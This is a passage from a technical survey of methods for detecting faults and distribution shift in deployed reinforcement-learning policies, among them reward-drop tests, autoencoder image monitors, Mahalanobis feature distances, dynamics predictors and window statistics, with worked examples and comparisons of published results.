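A policy trained by reinforcement learning has a reward formula, which the feeding robot lacked. An operator who can still evaluate that formula after training can check whether the rewards have dropped. Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Drift Detection in Episodic Data*, developed a statistical test for such a drop and a way to set its threshold from a target false alarm rate. A revised version, *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, followed in 2021.

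Greenberg describes the intended use in a summary of the work. Engineers train a policy, freeze it, test it and deploy it, for example in a self-driving car or an automatic insulin pump. The test recordings become the reference set, a collection of episodes whose rewards the engineers accept as valid. Each episode has a fixed length of $T$ time steps. The monitor must then detect a drop in rewards as early as possible, so that a human driver can take over or a doctor can see the patient.

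### Rewards within an episode

HalfCheetah is a simulated two-dimensional robot that earns reward for running fast. Greenberg and Mannor recorded 10,000 episodes of a trained HalfCheetah policy, each 1,000 steps long. The variance of the reward changed throughout the episode. Rewards hundreds of steps apart were still correlated, and the correlation depended on where the two steps fell in the episode as well as on the gap between them. The standard run lengths for a CUSUM are calculated for independent readings from a single distribution, so they don't apply to these rewards.

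One solution is to treat each episode's total reward as a single reading. If every episode starts from its own random state, the totals are independent and an ordinary control chart will work. Gou and Lu's three-sigma rule for the final return is a test of this kind. But the chart can't raise an alarm until an episode ends, and the total gives every time step the same weight, regardless of how noisy its reward is.

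Greenberg and Mannor also assume that episodes are independent and identically distributed, but they assume very little about the rewards within an episode. They treat each episode as a vector of $T$ rewards with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_0$, and estimate both from the reference set. The diagonal entries of $\Sigma_0$ are the reward variances at each time step, and the other entries are the covariances between pairs of steps.

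With 1,000 time steps, the matrix has 500,500 distinct entries, far too many to estimate well. Greenberg and Mannor therefore average the rewards over short intervals before applying any test. In HalfCheetah they average every 25 consecutive rewards, which leaves 40 values per episode and 820 distinct entries.

### Weighting the time steps

The simplest model of a fault lowers the expected reward by the same amount $\epsilon$ at every time step and leaves the covariances alone. Greenberg and Mannor call this uniform degradation. Suppose also that the rewards are jointly normal, and let $x$ be the vector of recorded rewards, with normal mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. (If $x$ spans several episodes, $\Sigma$ has copies of $\Sigma_0$ along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.) With $f_0$ as the density of normal rewards and $f_1$ as the density after the drop,

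$$\log\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)} = -\epsilon\,\mathbf{1}^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)\;-\;\frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\,\mathbf{1}^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The quadratic terms in $x$ cancel because the covariance is the same in both cases. The data enter only through the weighted sum

$$s = W x, \qquad W = \mathbf{1}^\top\Sigma^{-1}.$$

The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that a test comparing the density ratio with a threshold is at least as likely to detect a drop as any other test with the same false alarm probability. The ratio rises as $s$ falls, so the best test raises an alarm when $s$ is low enough. The weights don't depend on the size of the drop, so the same test is best for every $\epsilon$, unlike a CUSUM, whose $k$ is set in advance.

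If the time steps are uncorrelated, each weight is one divided by that step's variance. If they are correlated, the weights are the row sums of the inverse covariance matrix, and some can be negative. For example, two steps with variances 1 and 4 and a correlation of 0.75 have weights of 1.43 and −0.29. The second step mostly repeats the noise of the first on a larger scale, so subtracting a little of it cancels some of that noise. This works well for a uniform drop, but if a fault lowers only the second reward, $s$ goes up and an alarm becomes less likely.

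The test can also run partway through an episode, using only the part of the covariance matrix that covers the steps so far. It can therefore raise an alarm even during the first episode after a change.

### The gain over a plain average

How much the weights help depends on the covariance matrix. After a uniform drop, an episode's total reward falls by $\epsilon T$, and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{\mathbf{1}^\top\Sigma_0\mathbf{1}}$. The weighted sum falls by $\epsilon\,\mathbf{1}^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}\mathbf{1}$, and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{\mathbf{1}^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}\mathbf{1}}$. Measured in standard deviations, the two falls are

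$$\frac{\epsilon T}{\sqrt{\mathbf{1}^\top\Sigma_0\mathbf{1}}} \quad\text{and}\quad \epsilon\sqrt{\mathbf{1}^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}\mathbf{1}}.$$

Greenberg and Mannor define the gain $G$ as the second divided by the first. Let $a = \mathbf{1}^\top\Sigma_0\mathbf{1}$ be the variance of the total and $b = \mathbf{1}^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}\mathbf{1}$ the variance of the weighted sum. Then

$$G^2 = \frac{ab}{T^2}.$$

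Both falls grow with the square root of the number of episodes, so a plain average needs about $G^2$ times as many episodes to detect the same drop equally well.

Take an episode of two uncorrelated steps with variances 1 and 100. Then $a = 1 + 100 = 101$ and $b = 1 + 0.01 = 1.01$, so

$$G^2 = \frac{1.01 \times 101}{4} \approx 25.5.$$

If both rewards drop by 0.5, and each test uses ten episodes with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the plain average detects the drop 9% of the time and the weighted test 48% of the time. The plain average would need about 255 episodes to match the weighted test. Nearly all of the gain comes from giving the noisy step very little weight, so testing the quiet step alone would be almost as good as the best test.

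$G$ is never less than 1, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The comparison also holds when rewards are not normally distributed if the test covers enough episodes, because sums over many independent episodes are close to normal. In that case the weighted test is still at least as good as the plain average, but some other test may be better than both.

According to Greenberg and Mannor, the gain grows as the eigenvalues of $\Sigma_0$ become more unequal. This is a useful rule of thumb, but their proof overlooks some exceptions. For example, two steps with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 give $\Sigma_0$ eigenvalues of 1.9 and 0.1, yet by symmetry the steps get the same weight, so $G$ is exactly 1.

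### Drops in part of an episode

Real changes are often not uniform. When Greenberg and Mannor altered HalfCheetah's gravity, its mass or the cost of using its motors, some changes lowered the reward fairly evenly and others lowered it mainly in certain stretches of the episode. They designed a second test, the partial degradation test, for a fault that affects only a fraction $p$ of the time steps:

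1. Subtract the normal mean from the recorded rewards and multiply the result by $\Sigma^{-1}$.
2. For each position in the episode, add up the transformed values from all the episodes under examination.
3. Keep the lowest fraction $p$ of these sums and discard the rest.
4. Add up the ones that remain, and raise an alarm if the result is too low.

The experiments used $p = 0.9$, so with HalfCheetah's 40 values the test keeps 36 sums and discards the four highest. A small $p$ would discard too much information. The exact optimal test for this model would have to search over combinations of time steps and include an extra term that depends on the unknown $\epsilon$. Leaving that term out makes the calculation easy, and Greenberg and Mannor prove that the test loses little detection power for small drops.

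They also ran several tests in parallel as a mixed test. In the main text, its components are the plain mean, the partial test, and Hotelling's test, a standard method for detecting a change of mean in any direction. An appendix describes a mixture of only the mean and the partial test. Different faults affect the components differently, so the mixture is less likely to miss a fault altogether. However, each component needs a stricter threshold to keep the overall false alarm rate the same.

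### A threshold from simulated histories

During operation the monitor repeats its test many times per episode, each time on the most recent episodes. It uses two look-back windows. The short one catches large drops quickly, and the long one collects enough data to reveal small ones. These are the settings for the three simulated tasks, with the number of checks worked out for a single test statistic:

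| | Pendulum | HalfCheetah | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps per episode | 200 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Reference episodes | 3,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Check times per episode | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| Look-back windows (episodes) | 3 and 30 | 5 and 50 | 3 and 30 |
| Episodes per block | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Checks per block | 1,200 | 4,000 | 600 |

Greenberg and Mannor wanted at most a 5% chance of any false alarm in a block. The Bonferroni correction would guarantee this limit by dividing 5% by the number of checks, which allows each HalfCheetah check a false alarm probability of only 0.00125%. However, successive windows share most of their data, so their false alarms tend to occur together and the correction is much stricter than necessary. The right threshold depends on how strongly the checks are related, and that is hard to calculate for rewards like these.

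Their solution is to simulate the whole schedule of checks, a method they call BFAR, for Bootstrap for False Alarm Rate control. It expresses each test result as a p-value, the probability that normal rewards would give a result at least as low. The monitor estimates this by comparing the result with those of many artificial stretches of the same length, made from reference episodes. BFAR then sets the threshold for the p-values:

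1. Draw episodes at random from the reference set, with replacement, and join them into an artificial history. For HalfCheetah this takes 100 episodes, 50 to fill the longer window and 50 to monitor.
2. Run every check in the schedule on this history, with both windows and every statistic in use, and don't stop at an alarm.
3. Keep the smallest p-value from the whole history.
4. Repeat this many times to get a collection of smallest p-values.
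5. Set the threshold at the 5% quantile of that collection.

A history contains an alarm exactly when its smallest p-value is below the threshold. The threshold is chosen so that this happens in 5% of the simulated histories, which accounts for repeated checks without a formula for how the checks are related.

The method must draw whole episodes, because drawing single time steps would destroy the correlations within an episode, and the artificial histories would then vary quite differently from real ones.

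With $B$ artificial stretches for comparison, no p-value can be lower than $1/(B+1)$. If more than 5% of the simulated histories reach this minimum, the threshold equals it and the monitor can never raise an alarm. The engineer then has to increase $B$ or accept more false alarms.

A 5% chance of a false alarm per 50 episodes means roughly one false alarm in 1,000 episodes, or a million time steps for HalfCheetah. The calculation took about half an hour per task and statistic on one processor core, and it only has to run once, before the policy goes into use.

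BFAR treats the reference set as an exact description of normal behaviour and, unlike Gandy and Kvaløy's bootstrap, adds no margin for an unrepresentative sample. It also uses the same episodes to estimate the weights and set the threshold. This probably does little harm with thousands of reference episodes, but it could matter with a few dozen.

### Results on three simulated tasks

Greenberg and Mannor trained one policy for Pendulum, where it has to keep a pole upright, and one for Humanoid, where it has to make a simulated person walk without falling. They froze both policies and then changed the tasks, for example by raising the penalty for motor use, adding noise to the actions, or altering gravity, mass, the length of the pole or the size of the legs. For each change they tested 100 blocks of episodes. Each block came after normal episodes, so they knew exactly when the change happened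 and could measure the detection delay.

Greenberg and Mannor used BFAR to set the thresholds for all the tests, including the CUSUM. For the CUSUM, they also divided each reward by the reference set's standard deviation at that time step, so that the test could benefit from the reference set. Other ways of scaling the rewards did not improve the CUSUM's results.

When the task did not change, every test had a false alarm rate close to 5% per block. An estimate from 100 blocks has a standard error of about two percentage points, so each test's rate is fairly rough, but agreement across three tasks makes the result more convincing.

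The new tests detected every increase in motor cost on all three tasks, usually within a few episodes. They also detected the added noise in Pendulum every time. The plain mean, the CUSUM and Hotelling's test rarely detected these changes. In Pendulum, the plain mean missed even a tripling of the motor cost. In HalfCheetah, the short window caught a 30% increase quickly, but detecting a 10% increase required the long one.

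A frozen policy doesn't use its reward, so a higher motor cost lowers the calculated reward without changing the robot's movements. This is a reasonable stand-in for more expensive energy, but it isn't a mechanical fault. It is also one of the changes for which Greenberg and Mannor consider a uniform drop in reward a plausible model. The noise in Pendulum is closer to a faulty motor and is better evidence that the method can detect faults.

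Weighting all time steps equally can make a drop in rewards much harder to detect. In some HalfCheetah scenarios, the three standard tests did better with the first 100 time steps of an episode than with one or even ten complete episodes, because the later steps are much noisier and including them hides the drop. Similarly, in the two-step example, the quiet step alone falls by $\epsilon$ standard deviations, the plain total of one episode by $0.20\,\epsilon$, and the total of ten episodes by only $0.63\,\epsilon$.

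In Pendulum, the variance at different time steps can differ by a factor of up to 100,000. Two uncorrelated steps with that ratio would have a $G^2$ of about 25,000, so it's not surprising that the weighted tests sometimes did better by orders of magnitude. When Greenberg and Mannor shortened the pole, the average reward went up, but the weighted tests still raised alarms because the rewards at the heavily weighted steps had fallen. They regard this as a useful early warning of a change that could become harmful, but an operator who cares only about the total reward would call it a false alarm.

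A longer pole causes the opposite problem. Some rewards fall, but the heavily weighted ones rise slightly, so the weighted test misses the drop. Suppose that in the two-step example the noisy reward falls by 20 and the quiet one rises by 0.3. With weights of 0.01 and 1, the weighted sum changes by $-0.2 + 0.3 = +0.1$, which is slightly better than normal. The plain total falls by 19.7, nearly two of its standard deviations.

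The partial test worked for some uneven changes, such as increased gravity in HalfCheetah, but it did not work well in Pendulum because the weights were too extreme. Only the mixed test gave reasonable results in every scenario, because it includes the plain mean, and its results were never much worse than those of its best component. It seems the safest choice for a fault that nobody can describe in advance.

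### How many reference episodes are enough

A real robot can't produce 10,000 reference episodes overnight, as a simulator can. Greenberg and Mannor repeated some of their HalfCheetah tests with between 100 and 10,000 reference episodes. With 100, the largest weights went to the right time steps, though some of the smaller ones were noisy. With 300, the false alarm rate was reliable, and results with 3,000 were almost the same as with 10,000. Detection rates in the two scenarios they tried, a 30% increase in motor cost and a 10% reduction in gravity, were similar for every size of reference set.

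These were single tests on a fixed amount of data, whereas a monitor in operation checks repeatedly. The threshold for repeated checks depends on the smallest of thousands of p-values, which comes from the far tail of the distribution, so estimating that threshold may well take more than 300 episodes.

The number of reference episodes also has a hard lower limit. With 20 episodes of 40 values each, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse, so the weights can't be computed. Greenberg and Mannor suggest averaging over longer intervals or assuming that distant time steps are uncorrelated. Either would help, but would make the description of normal behaviour cruder.

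### Episodes that resemble their neighbours

The false alarm rate depends on the assumption that episodes are independent, which holds in a simulator that resets to a random state each time. But a real robot's episodes from one warm afternoon share the same temperature, lighting and battery, so they may all be slightly worse than average without any fault. BFAR shuffles the episodes, so its artificial histories contain such runs of worse episodes only by chance.

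Even a weak correlation between episodes can cause many more false alarms. The average of 50 independent episodes has a standard deviation 0.14 times that of one episode, but this rises to 0.34 times if every pair of episodes has a correlation of 0.1. A threshold set three standard deviations below the mean by assuming independence is then only 1.2 standard deviations below it, and the chance of a false alarm at a single check rises from 0.13% to about 11%. The effect is largest for long windows, which are best at detecting small drops.

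The method also assumes that a given time step is comparable across episodes, a weakness it shares with the time-indexed robot monitor of 2011.

### When nobody can observe the reward

Monitoring the reward requires no access to the policy's internals and no model of the environment. It also measures something the designers cared about, so an unusual situation that leaves the reward unchanged causes no alarm. But a simulator can compute the reward from the exact position and speed of every part, which a robot in a kitchen may be unable to measure. If the reward is given only at the end of an episode, each episode provides a single number and the weighted test has no advantage over an ordinary one.

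Greenberg and Mannor point out that the tests work for any signal recorded over repeated episodes, not just rewards, and for several signals together, but the size of the covariance matrix grows with the square of the number of signals. The feeding robot's 17 signals, at 40 values each, would need a matrix with 231,540 distinct entries. Sensor readings can also be abnormally high or low, so tests for a drop would have to run twice, once for falls and once for rises.

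*Testing Stationarity And Change Point Detection In Reinforcement Learning* (2022) combines a test for changes over time with algorithms that keep improving the policy, and applies the combined method to data from the 2018 Intern Health Study. It aims to learn a better policy as conditions change, whereas Greenberg and Mannor's policy stays fixed.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) is closer to the problem of the missing reward, because it deals with models whose errors nobody can observe in use. It estimates the errors instead, and raises an alarm when the estimated rate of large errors exceeds the rate in a calibration set by more than a chosen tolerance, after allowing for repeated checks and for uncertainty in the estimates. Such a tolerance would also be useful for rewards, because Greenberg and Mannor's test will flag any drop, however trivial, if it has enough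 data. They list permitting a small drop as future research.

A robot monitor could use the same approach by training a second model to predict the reward from camera images and joint angles while the true reward is still available. The second model's predictions would probably be least reliable in the unfamiliar conditions that a fault creates.

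## Measuring distance from normal states and dynamics, 2020 to 2025

Some policies have no reward to monitor, and for others the reward comes too late to help. A network that keeps a car in its lane usually learns by copying a human driver's steering, without any reward. The clearest sign of failure is a crash, which a monitor should help prevent. Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, point out that nobody knows the best steering angle for a new situation. Even if somebody did, it would be hard to say how large an error matters, because a car can take the same bend at different angles depending on its speed. Their monitor therefore checks whether the camera images look like those from normal driving, and doesn't use the steering.

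### Reconstruction error in driving images

The monitor, SelfOracle, came out as a preprint in 2019 and at a conference in 2020. It trains an autoencoder on images from normal driving and scores each new image by how badly the autoencoder reconstructs it. For an image $x$ with width $W$, height $H$ and $C$ colour channels, and a reconstruction $x'$, the score is the mean squared error

$$e = \frac{1}{WHC}\sum_{i,j,c}\big(x_{ijc}-x'_{ijc}\big)^2.$$

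If the errors at single pixels are roughly normal but have different variances, $e$ roughly follows a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities. SelfOracle fits this curve to the errors on the training images. For a chosen false alarm probability $\epsilon$, the threshold is

$$\theta = F^{-1}(1-\epsilon),$$

where $F$ is the cumulative distribution of the fitted curve.

In one example, Stocco and Calzana get a gamma distribution with a shape parameter of 15. This puts the threshold at 1.46 times the average error for $\epsilon = 5\%$ and 1.70 times for $\epsilon = 1\%$. A normal distribution with the same mean and spread would put the 1% threshold at only 1.60 times the average. About 2% of errors from the gamma distribution exceed that value, so ignoring the skew would double the false alarms.

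SelfOracle fits the curve to errors on the same images that trained the autoencoder. The autoencoder probably reconstructs these images better than new ones, so the threshold may be too low and cause more false alarms. During driving, SelfOracle makes false alarms rarer by averaging the last few errors before comparing them with the threshold, so that one strange frame doesn't cause an alarm.

Stocco and Calzana tested SelfOracle in a driving simulator with three tracks and three driving networks. They recorded training images in good conditions and then ran 72 simulations of two laps each. Nine simulations had normal conditions. The others had a day-night cycle, rain, snow or fog, or the cycle combined with one kind of weather. They divided the recordings into windows of 30 frames, about three seconds. An alarm counted as a correct prediction if it came in the window that ended 50 frames,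 or more than four seconds, before the car crashed or left the road.

The table gives the results for $\epsilon = 5\%$. The LSTM version predicts each frame from earlier ones instead of reconstructing it. DeepRoad is an older method that measures an image's distance from the nearest training images. Stocco and Calzana wrote their own version of DeepRoad because the original code was unavailable.

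| Method | Area under ROC curve | Crashes and road departures predicted | False alarms per window, altered conditions | False alarms per window, normal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.924 | 77.0% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Simple autoencoder | 0.907 | 72.4% | 10.6% | 5.2% |
| LSTM | 0.915 | 9.8% | 0.7% | 0% |
| DeepRoad | 0.799 | 32.7% | 9.7% | 5.4% |

The LSTM version separated dangerous windows from normal ones about as well as the autoencoders did, but it predicted fewer than one in ten crashes. Its threshold was evidently far too high because the curve used to set it fit badly.

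For the two autoencoders, the false alarm rate in normal conditions was close to the intended 5%. Stocco and Calzana take this as evidence that the gamma distribution fits. The evidence is weakened because they fitted the distribution to single frames but counted false alarms in windows of smoothed errors, leaving out repeated false alarms in quick succession. With $\epsilon = 1\%$, the variational autoencoder predicted 56% of crashes and road departures, and its false alarm rate in normal conditions was only 0.2%.

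A false-alarm rate of 5% would be too high for a car, even if the threshold achieved it exactly. With one window every three seconds, a rate of 4.6% means about 55 false alarms an hour on a familiar road in good weather, and a rate of 0.2% still means two or three.

Predictions were nearly as good six seconds ahead as closer to the crash. Stocco and Calzana advise caution about this result because the simulated weather changed smoothly and the images may have looked unusual long before the car was in danger. Many false alarms in altered conditions probably came from driving that looked strange but was safe, a problem that later monitors were designed to address.

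SelfOracle also can't detect a fault until the fault changes the images. If the wheels turn only half as far as the network commands, the images look ordinary until the car has drifted somewhere unfamiliar.

### Distance in the policy's own features

Mean squared error gives every pixel the same weight, whether it shows the edge of the road or a cloud. A monitor can instead use the policy network's features, the numbers its last layers compute to select an action. *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) takes this approach. Zhang, Sun and colleagues published a later version, called MDX, in *A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

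MDX is for policies that select from a list of actions, such as the joystick positions in an Atari game. It sorts the normal states by the action the policy took in them. For each action $a$, it computes the mean $\mu_a$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_a$ of the features. The score of a new state $s$ with features $f(s)$ is its squared Mahalanobis distance from the closest group:

$$D^2(s) = \min_a\; \big(f(s)-\mu_a\big)^\top \Sigma_a^{-1}\big(f(s)-\mu_a\big).$$

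This distance is measured in standard deviations and accounts for correlations. Separate groups are useful because the states that lead to "left" and "right" may form two clusters. A single distribution fitted to both would be centred in the gap between them, so the monitor would score states in that gap as the most normal.

If the features in a group are jointly Gaussian, the squared distance of a normal state from its group's mean follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per feature. With two features, the squared distance exceeds $c$ with probability $e^{-c/2}$, so the 5% cutoff is $-2\ln 0.05 = 5.99$.

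Suppose that the states leading to "left" have two features, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that the correlation between them is 0.8. For a new state with features $u$ and $v$, the squared distance from this group is

$$D^2_{\text{left}} = \frac{u^2 - 1.6\,uv + v^2}{0.36}.$$

The state $(2, 2)$ has a squared distance of $1.6/0.36 = 4.44$, which is below the cutoff. About 11% of normal "left" states are further out. The state $(1.5, -1.5)$ has a squared distance of $8.1/0.36 = 22.5$, which only about one normal "left" state in 77,000 would exceed. Its squared distance is larger, even though it is closer to the mean in Euclidean distance (2.1 versus 2.8), because it breaks the pattern of the two features rising and falling together.

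Now suppose that the "right" states are centred on $(2, -2)$, with variances of 1 and no correlation. The state $(1.5, -1.5)$ has a squared distance of 0.5 from that group, so the minimum is 0.5 and there is no alarm. Taking the minimum can only lower the score, so the false alarm rate per state is at most 5% if the features are normally distributed. Keeping the rate for a whole run to 5% would take a much higher cutoff. Taking the minimum also means that MDX can miss a wrong action, because it still treats a state typical of "right" as normal when the policy moves left.

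Hidden faults in the reference data cause a different problem. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in 95% of the recorded states, but a fault set it to 10 in the other 5%. The overall mean is then 0.5 and the variance 5.7. A new value of 4 has a squared distance of 2.1 from that mean, well below the 5% cutoff of 3.84 for one feature. Without the faulty recordings, its squared distance would be 16. The robust version of MDX estimates the mean and covariance from a tightly clustered majority of the data, so a few outliers have little effect.

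There is also a distribution-free version, which replaces the chi-squared cutoff with one set by conformal prediction from the distances of normal states.

The 2021 tests used Atari games and three kinds of abnormal state: observations with random noise, with small changes calculated to mislead the network, or from a different environment. Zhang and colleagues added classical control tasks and driving scenarios. Tests like these show whether a monitor can recognise an odd observation. They are less informative about whether it can detect a weak motor, which may produce only ordinary observations in an unusual order.

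The policy's features may also fail to distinguish an unfamiliar object from familiar ones, because a network trained to select actions may discard information it doesn't need for that purpose. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (2026) instead measures distance in a separately learned summary of a physical system's observations. When the distance is large, another controller takes over from the learned policy.

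### Predicting the next state

A weak motor is easier to detect from the system's dynamics, or how one state leads to the next. A monitor can learn the normal dynamics from fault-free runs, predict each new state, and use the prediction error as its score. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) does this with a recurrent implicit quantile network (RIQN).

When the environment is noisy, several next states may be equally plausible, so RIQN learns quantiles of the next state instead of a single prediction. Let $q$ be the predicted quantile at level $\tau$ and $y$ the value that occurs. The basic training penalty is $\tau(y-q)$ if the prediction was too low and $(1-\tau)(q-y)$ if it was too high. With $\tau = 0.9$, the penalty is 0.9 for a prediction one unit too low and 0.1 for one that is one unit too high. The prediction with the lowest average penalty is therefore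 the value that $y$ exceeds 10% of the time. RIQN uses a variant of this penalty that is smoother near zero.

The recurrent part of the network carries information forward from earlier states. RIQN predicts several steps ahead by feeding its predictions back in as inputs. The score is the difference between the predicted and observed states.

Danesh and Fern tested four sensor faults: random noise, sensor shutdown, calibration error, and gradual drift. They also changed the dynamics by adding wind from the left or right, altering gravity, or giving the simulated agent a different body. RIQN outperformed several other detectors. The simpler predictors included a random forest and a recurrent network similar to RIQN but with a single output value.

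*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) describes PEDM, a detector that uses an ensemble of neural networks. Each network predicts a probability distribution for the next state from the policy's action as well as the current state. The spread of each distribution allows for ordinary noise. The networks' predictions tend to differ most where training data were scarce. PEDM computes its score by comparing the predictions with the actual next state.

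Haider and colleagues tested PEDM in Danesh and Fern's environments and in familiar simulated tasks to which they added new changes. They multiplied the actions by a factor, added noise or a constant to them, changed the body's mass, or applied an outside force. Each change had a minor and a severe version. They report that PEDM detected the changes better than existing methods from related fields.

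Both groups judged their detectors by the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't require a threshold. To use either detector, an engineer could set a threshold from its prediction errors on normal runs held back from training.

A hypothetical cart shows how state distance and prediction error differ. Its normal speeds have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres per second. At each step, a motor command $a$ changes the speed by $0.1a$, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. One monitor measures how far the speed reading is from the normal mean. The other predicts the next reading from the current reading and the command, then measures the error.

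| Event | Distance from normal speeds | One-step prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| The motor loses half its power, so a command of 1 takes the speed from 0.5 to 0.55 instead of 0.6 | 1.1 standard deviations | 5 standard deviations |
| Someone starts the cart at 3 metres per second | 6 standard deviations | about 0, if the predictor extrapolates well |
| The speed sensor starts to read 0.2 too high | rises by 0.4 standard deviations | 20 standard deviations once, then about 0 |

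With the weak motor, the cart reaches a speed seen in normal runs, but its dynamics have changed, so only the prediction error reveals the fault. When the cart starts too fast, its dynamics are normal, but the policy may fail at that speed, and only the distance from normal states gives a warning.

The faulty sensor is hard for both monitors to detect. Its wrong readings are still within the normal range. After the first jump, the offset affects both the current reading and the next one, so it cancels out of the prediction error. A rule that waits for several high errors in a row would miss this fault, and the policy would keep acting on the wrong speed.

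A prediction error also depends on what the policy is doing. If the command is 0.1 instead of 1, losing half the motor's power shifts the next speed by only half a standard deviation of the noise. A CUSUM with the earlier settings would take 38 steps on average to detect that. Predicting ten steps ahead is another way to accumulate evidence. If the command stays at 0.1, the missing speed adds up to 0.05 while the noise's standard deviation grows only to about 0.032, so the shift becomes 1.6 standard deviations. But the predictor's own errors also accumulate, as they can when RIQN feeds its predictions back in.

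*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) distinguishes unfamiliar states from altered dynamics in the same way, and argues that detectors of altered dynamics cannot identify an unfamiliar state as the cause. To address this, it learns normal transitions with a variational autoencoder and sets a conformal threshold on the reconstruction error. Either an unfamiliar state or an abnormal next state could then make a transition hard to reconstruct. In *DEEDEE*, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) object that this method is sensitive to errors in the learned model and to the quality of its reconstructions.

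### Simple statistics against learned predictors

DEEDEE, which came out in October 2025, is a simplified version of the detector DEXTER and doesn't predict anything. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues introduced DEXTER in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), where they argue that tests with independent noise at each step are unrealistic because many real disturbances are correlated over time.

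Slowly changing sensor noise is much harder for a one-step predictor to detect than independent noise, even though the readings are just as wrong. In a system like the cart, the prediction error consists mostly of differences between successive noise values. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, these differences have a standard deviation of 1.41 when successive values are independent, but only 0.32 when their correlation is 0.95.

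DEXTER divides each signal into short windows and computes 794 statistics per window, such as the median, autocorrelation and frequency content. It scores these statistics with an isolation forest, which splits data at random until each point is on its own. Unusual points tend to need fewer splits. Each signal has its own forest, and the overall score is the average across signals.

DEEDEE keeps the forests but uses only two statistics. One is the mean of the window. The other measures how similar the latest reading $x_w$ is to the earlier ones:

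$$k = s\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{w-1}(x_w-x_i)^2\right),$$

where $w$ is the length of the window, and $s$ and $\sigma$ are settings. Aljaafari and colleagues used $s = 1.5$ and windows of ten readings.

In an example with windows shortened to four readings, $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ and $(0, 2, 0, 2)$ have the same mean. With $\sigma^2 = 8$, $k$ is 1.5 for the steady window and 0.55 for the oscillating one. If the oscillation grows to $(-1, 3, -1, 3)$, the mean is still 1 but $k$ falls to 0.03. DEEDEE can therefore respond to growing oscillation even if the average reading doesn't change. Such oscillation may be a sign that a controller is becoming unstable.

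Aljaafari and colleagues compared DEEDEE with DEXTER, PEDM and two statistical changepoint detectors. They described RIQN but did not include it in the comparison. The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart and two simulated arm tasks, Reacher and Pusher. Each detector had 45 training episodes and 100 test episodes, in which a disturbance started partway through and lasted until the end. Some tests added correlated noise to the observations or to the state itself, at levels that reduced the total reward by 1%, 25% or 50%. Others used the changes that Haider and colleagues had introduced.

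The table gives the average published area under the ROC curve for each group of tests. Each area measures how well a detector separates time steps before the disturbance began from those after it, rather than normal runs from faulty ones.

| Tests | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated noise in observations (12) | 0.622 | 0.806 | 0.855 |
| Correlated noise in the state (12) | 0.569 | 0.697 | 0.791 |
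| Changes to Pusher (10) | 0.744 | 0.843 | 0.835 |
| Minor changes to Reacher (5) | 0.640 | 0.760 | 0.694 |
| Severe changes to Reacher (5) | 0.892 | 0.708 | 0.678 |

The simple statistics did best on correlated noise, consistent with the argument about successive differences. The changepoint detectors averaged about 0.6 on those tests and were close to chance on Reacher. Both of DEEDEE's statistics contributed to its results. For the changes to Reacher, the similarity alone scored 0.50 to 0.55, close to chance, and the mean alone scored 0.63 to 0.70.

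PEDM did far better than the other detectors on severe changes to Reacher. It scored at least 0.95 on four of the five changes, but only 0.56 on the fifth, a change in body mass. Its results also depended heavily on the task. When the severe change multiplied the actions by a factor, PEDM scored 0.95 on Reacher but 0.50 on Pusher, which is no better than guessing. An engineer choosing between these detectors would have to test them on the actual robot, with faults it could plausibly develop.

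Aljaafari and colleagues write that DEEDEE beat PEDM in all 12 tests with noisy observations, but their own figures show PEDM ahead in one of them, 0.87 to 0.82. They also emphasise that DEEDEE trains quickly, in about two seconds compared with four minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER. Training speed matters little if training happens once before deployment, but a score that takes little computation is useful on a robot with limited computing power.

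A more serious doubt is whether the training data was free of faults. According to the paper, the training episodes came from the same procedure as the test episodes, which introduces a disturbance into every episode. The paper doesn't make clear whether the detectors trained only on the part before the disturbance. If they trained on whole episodes, they learned some of the disturbed behaviour as normal, and their scores may be quite different with a fault-free baseline.

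## Comparing injected faults with fault-free records, 2021 to 2026

Fault injection means adding a fault on purpose, so the tester knows what the fault is and at which step it starts. Running the same policy with and without the fault then gives a clean comparison. Greenberg and Mannor injected faults by changing gravity and mass in the simulated world. From 2021, several groups also injected faults into the computers and software that run a robot, and compared the results with fault-free records of weights, internal signals or movements.

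### Flipped bits in a policy's weights

A policy's weights are stored in memory as bits. A particle strike or a voltage dip can flip a bit, and a manufacturing defect can hold one at 0 or 1 permanently. In *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems*, Wan, Anwar and colleagues (2021) injected both kinds of fault into policies trained by reinforcement learning. One policy had to cross Grid World, a grid of cells with a goal and some traps. Another had to fly a simulated drone as far as possible without a collision, using images from its front camera.

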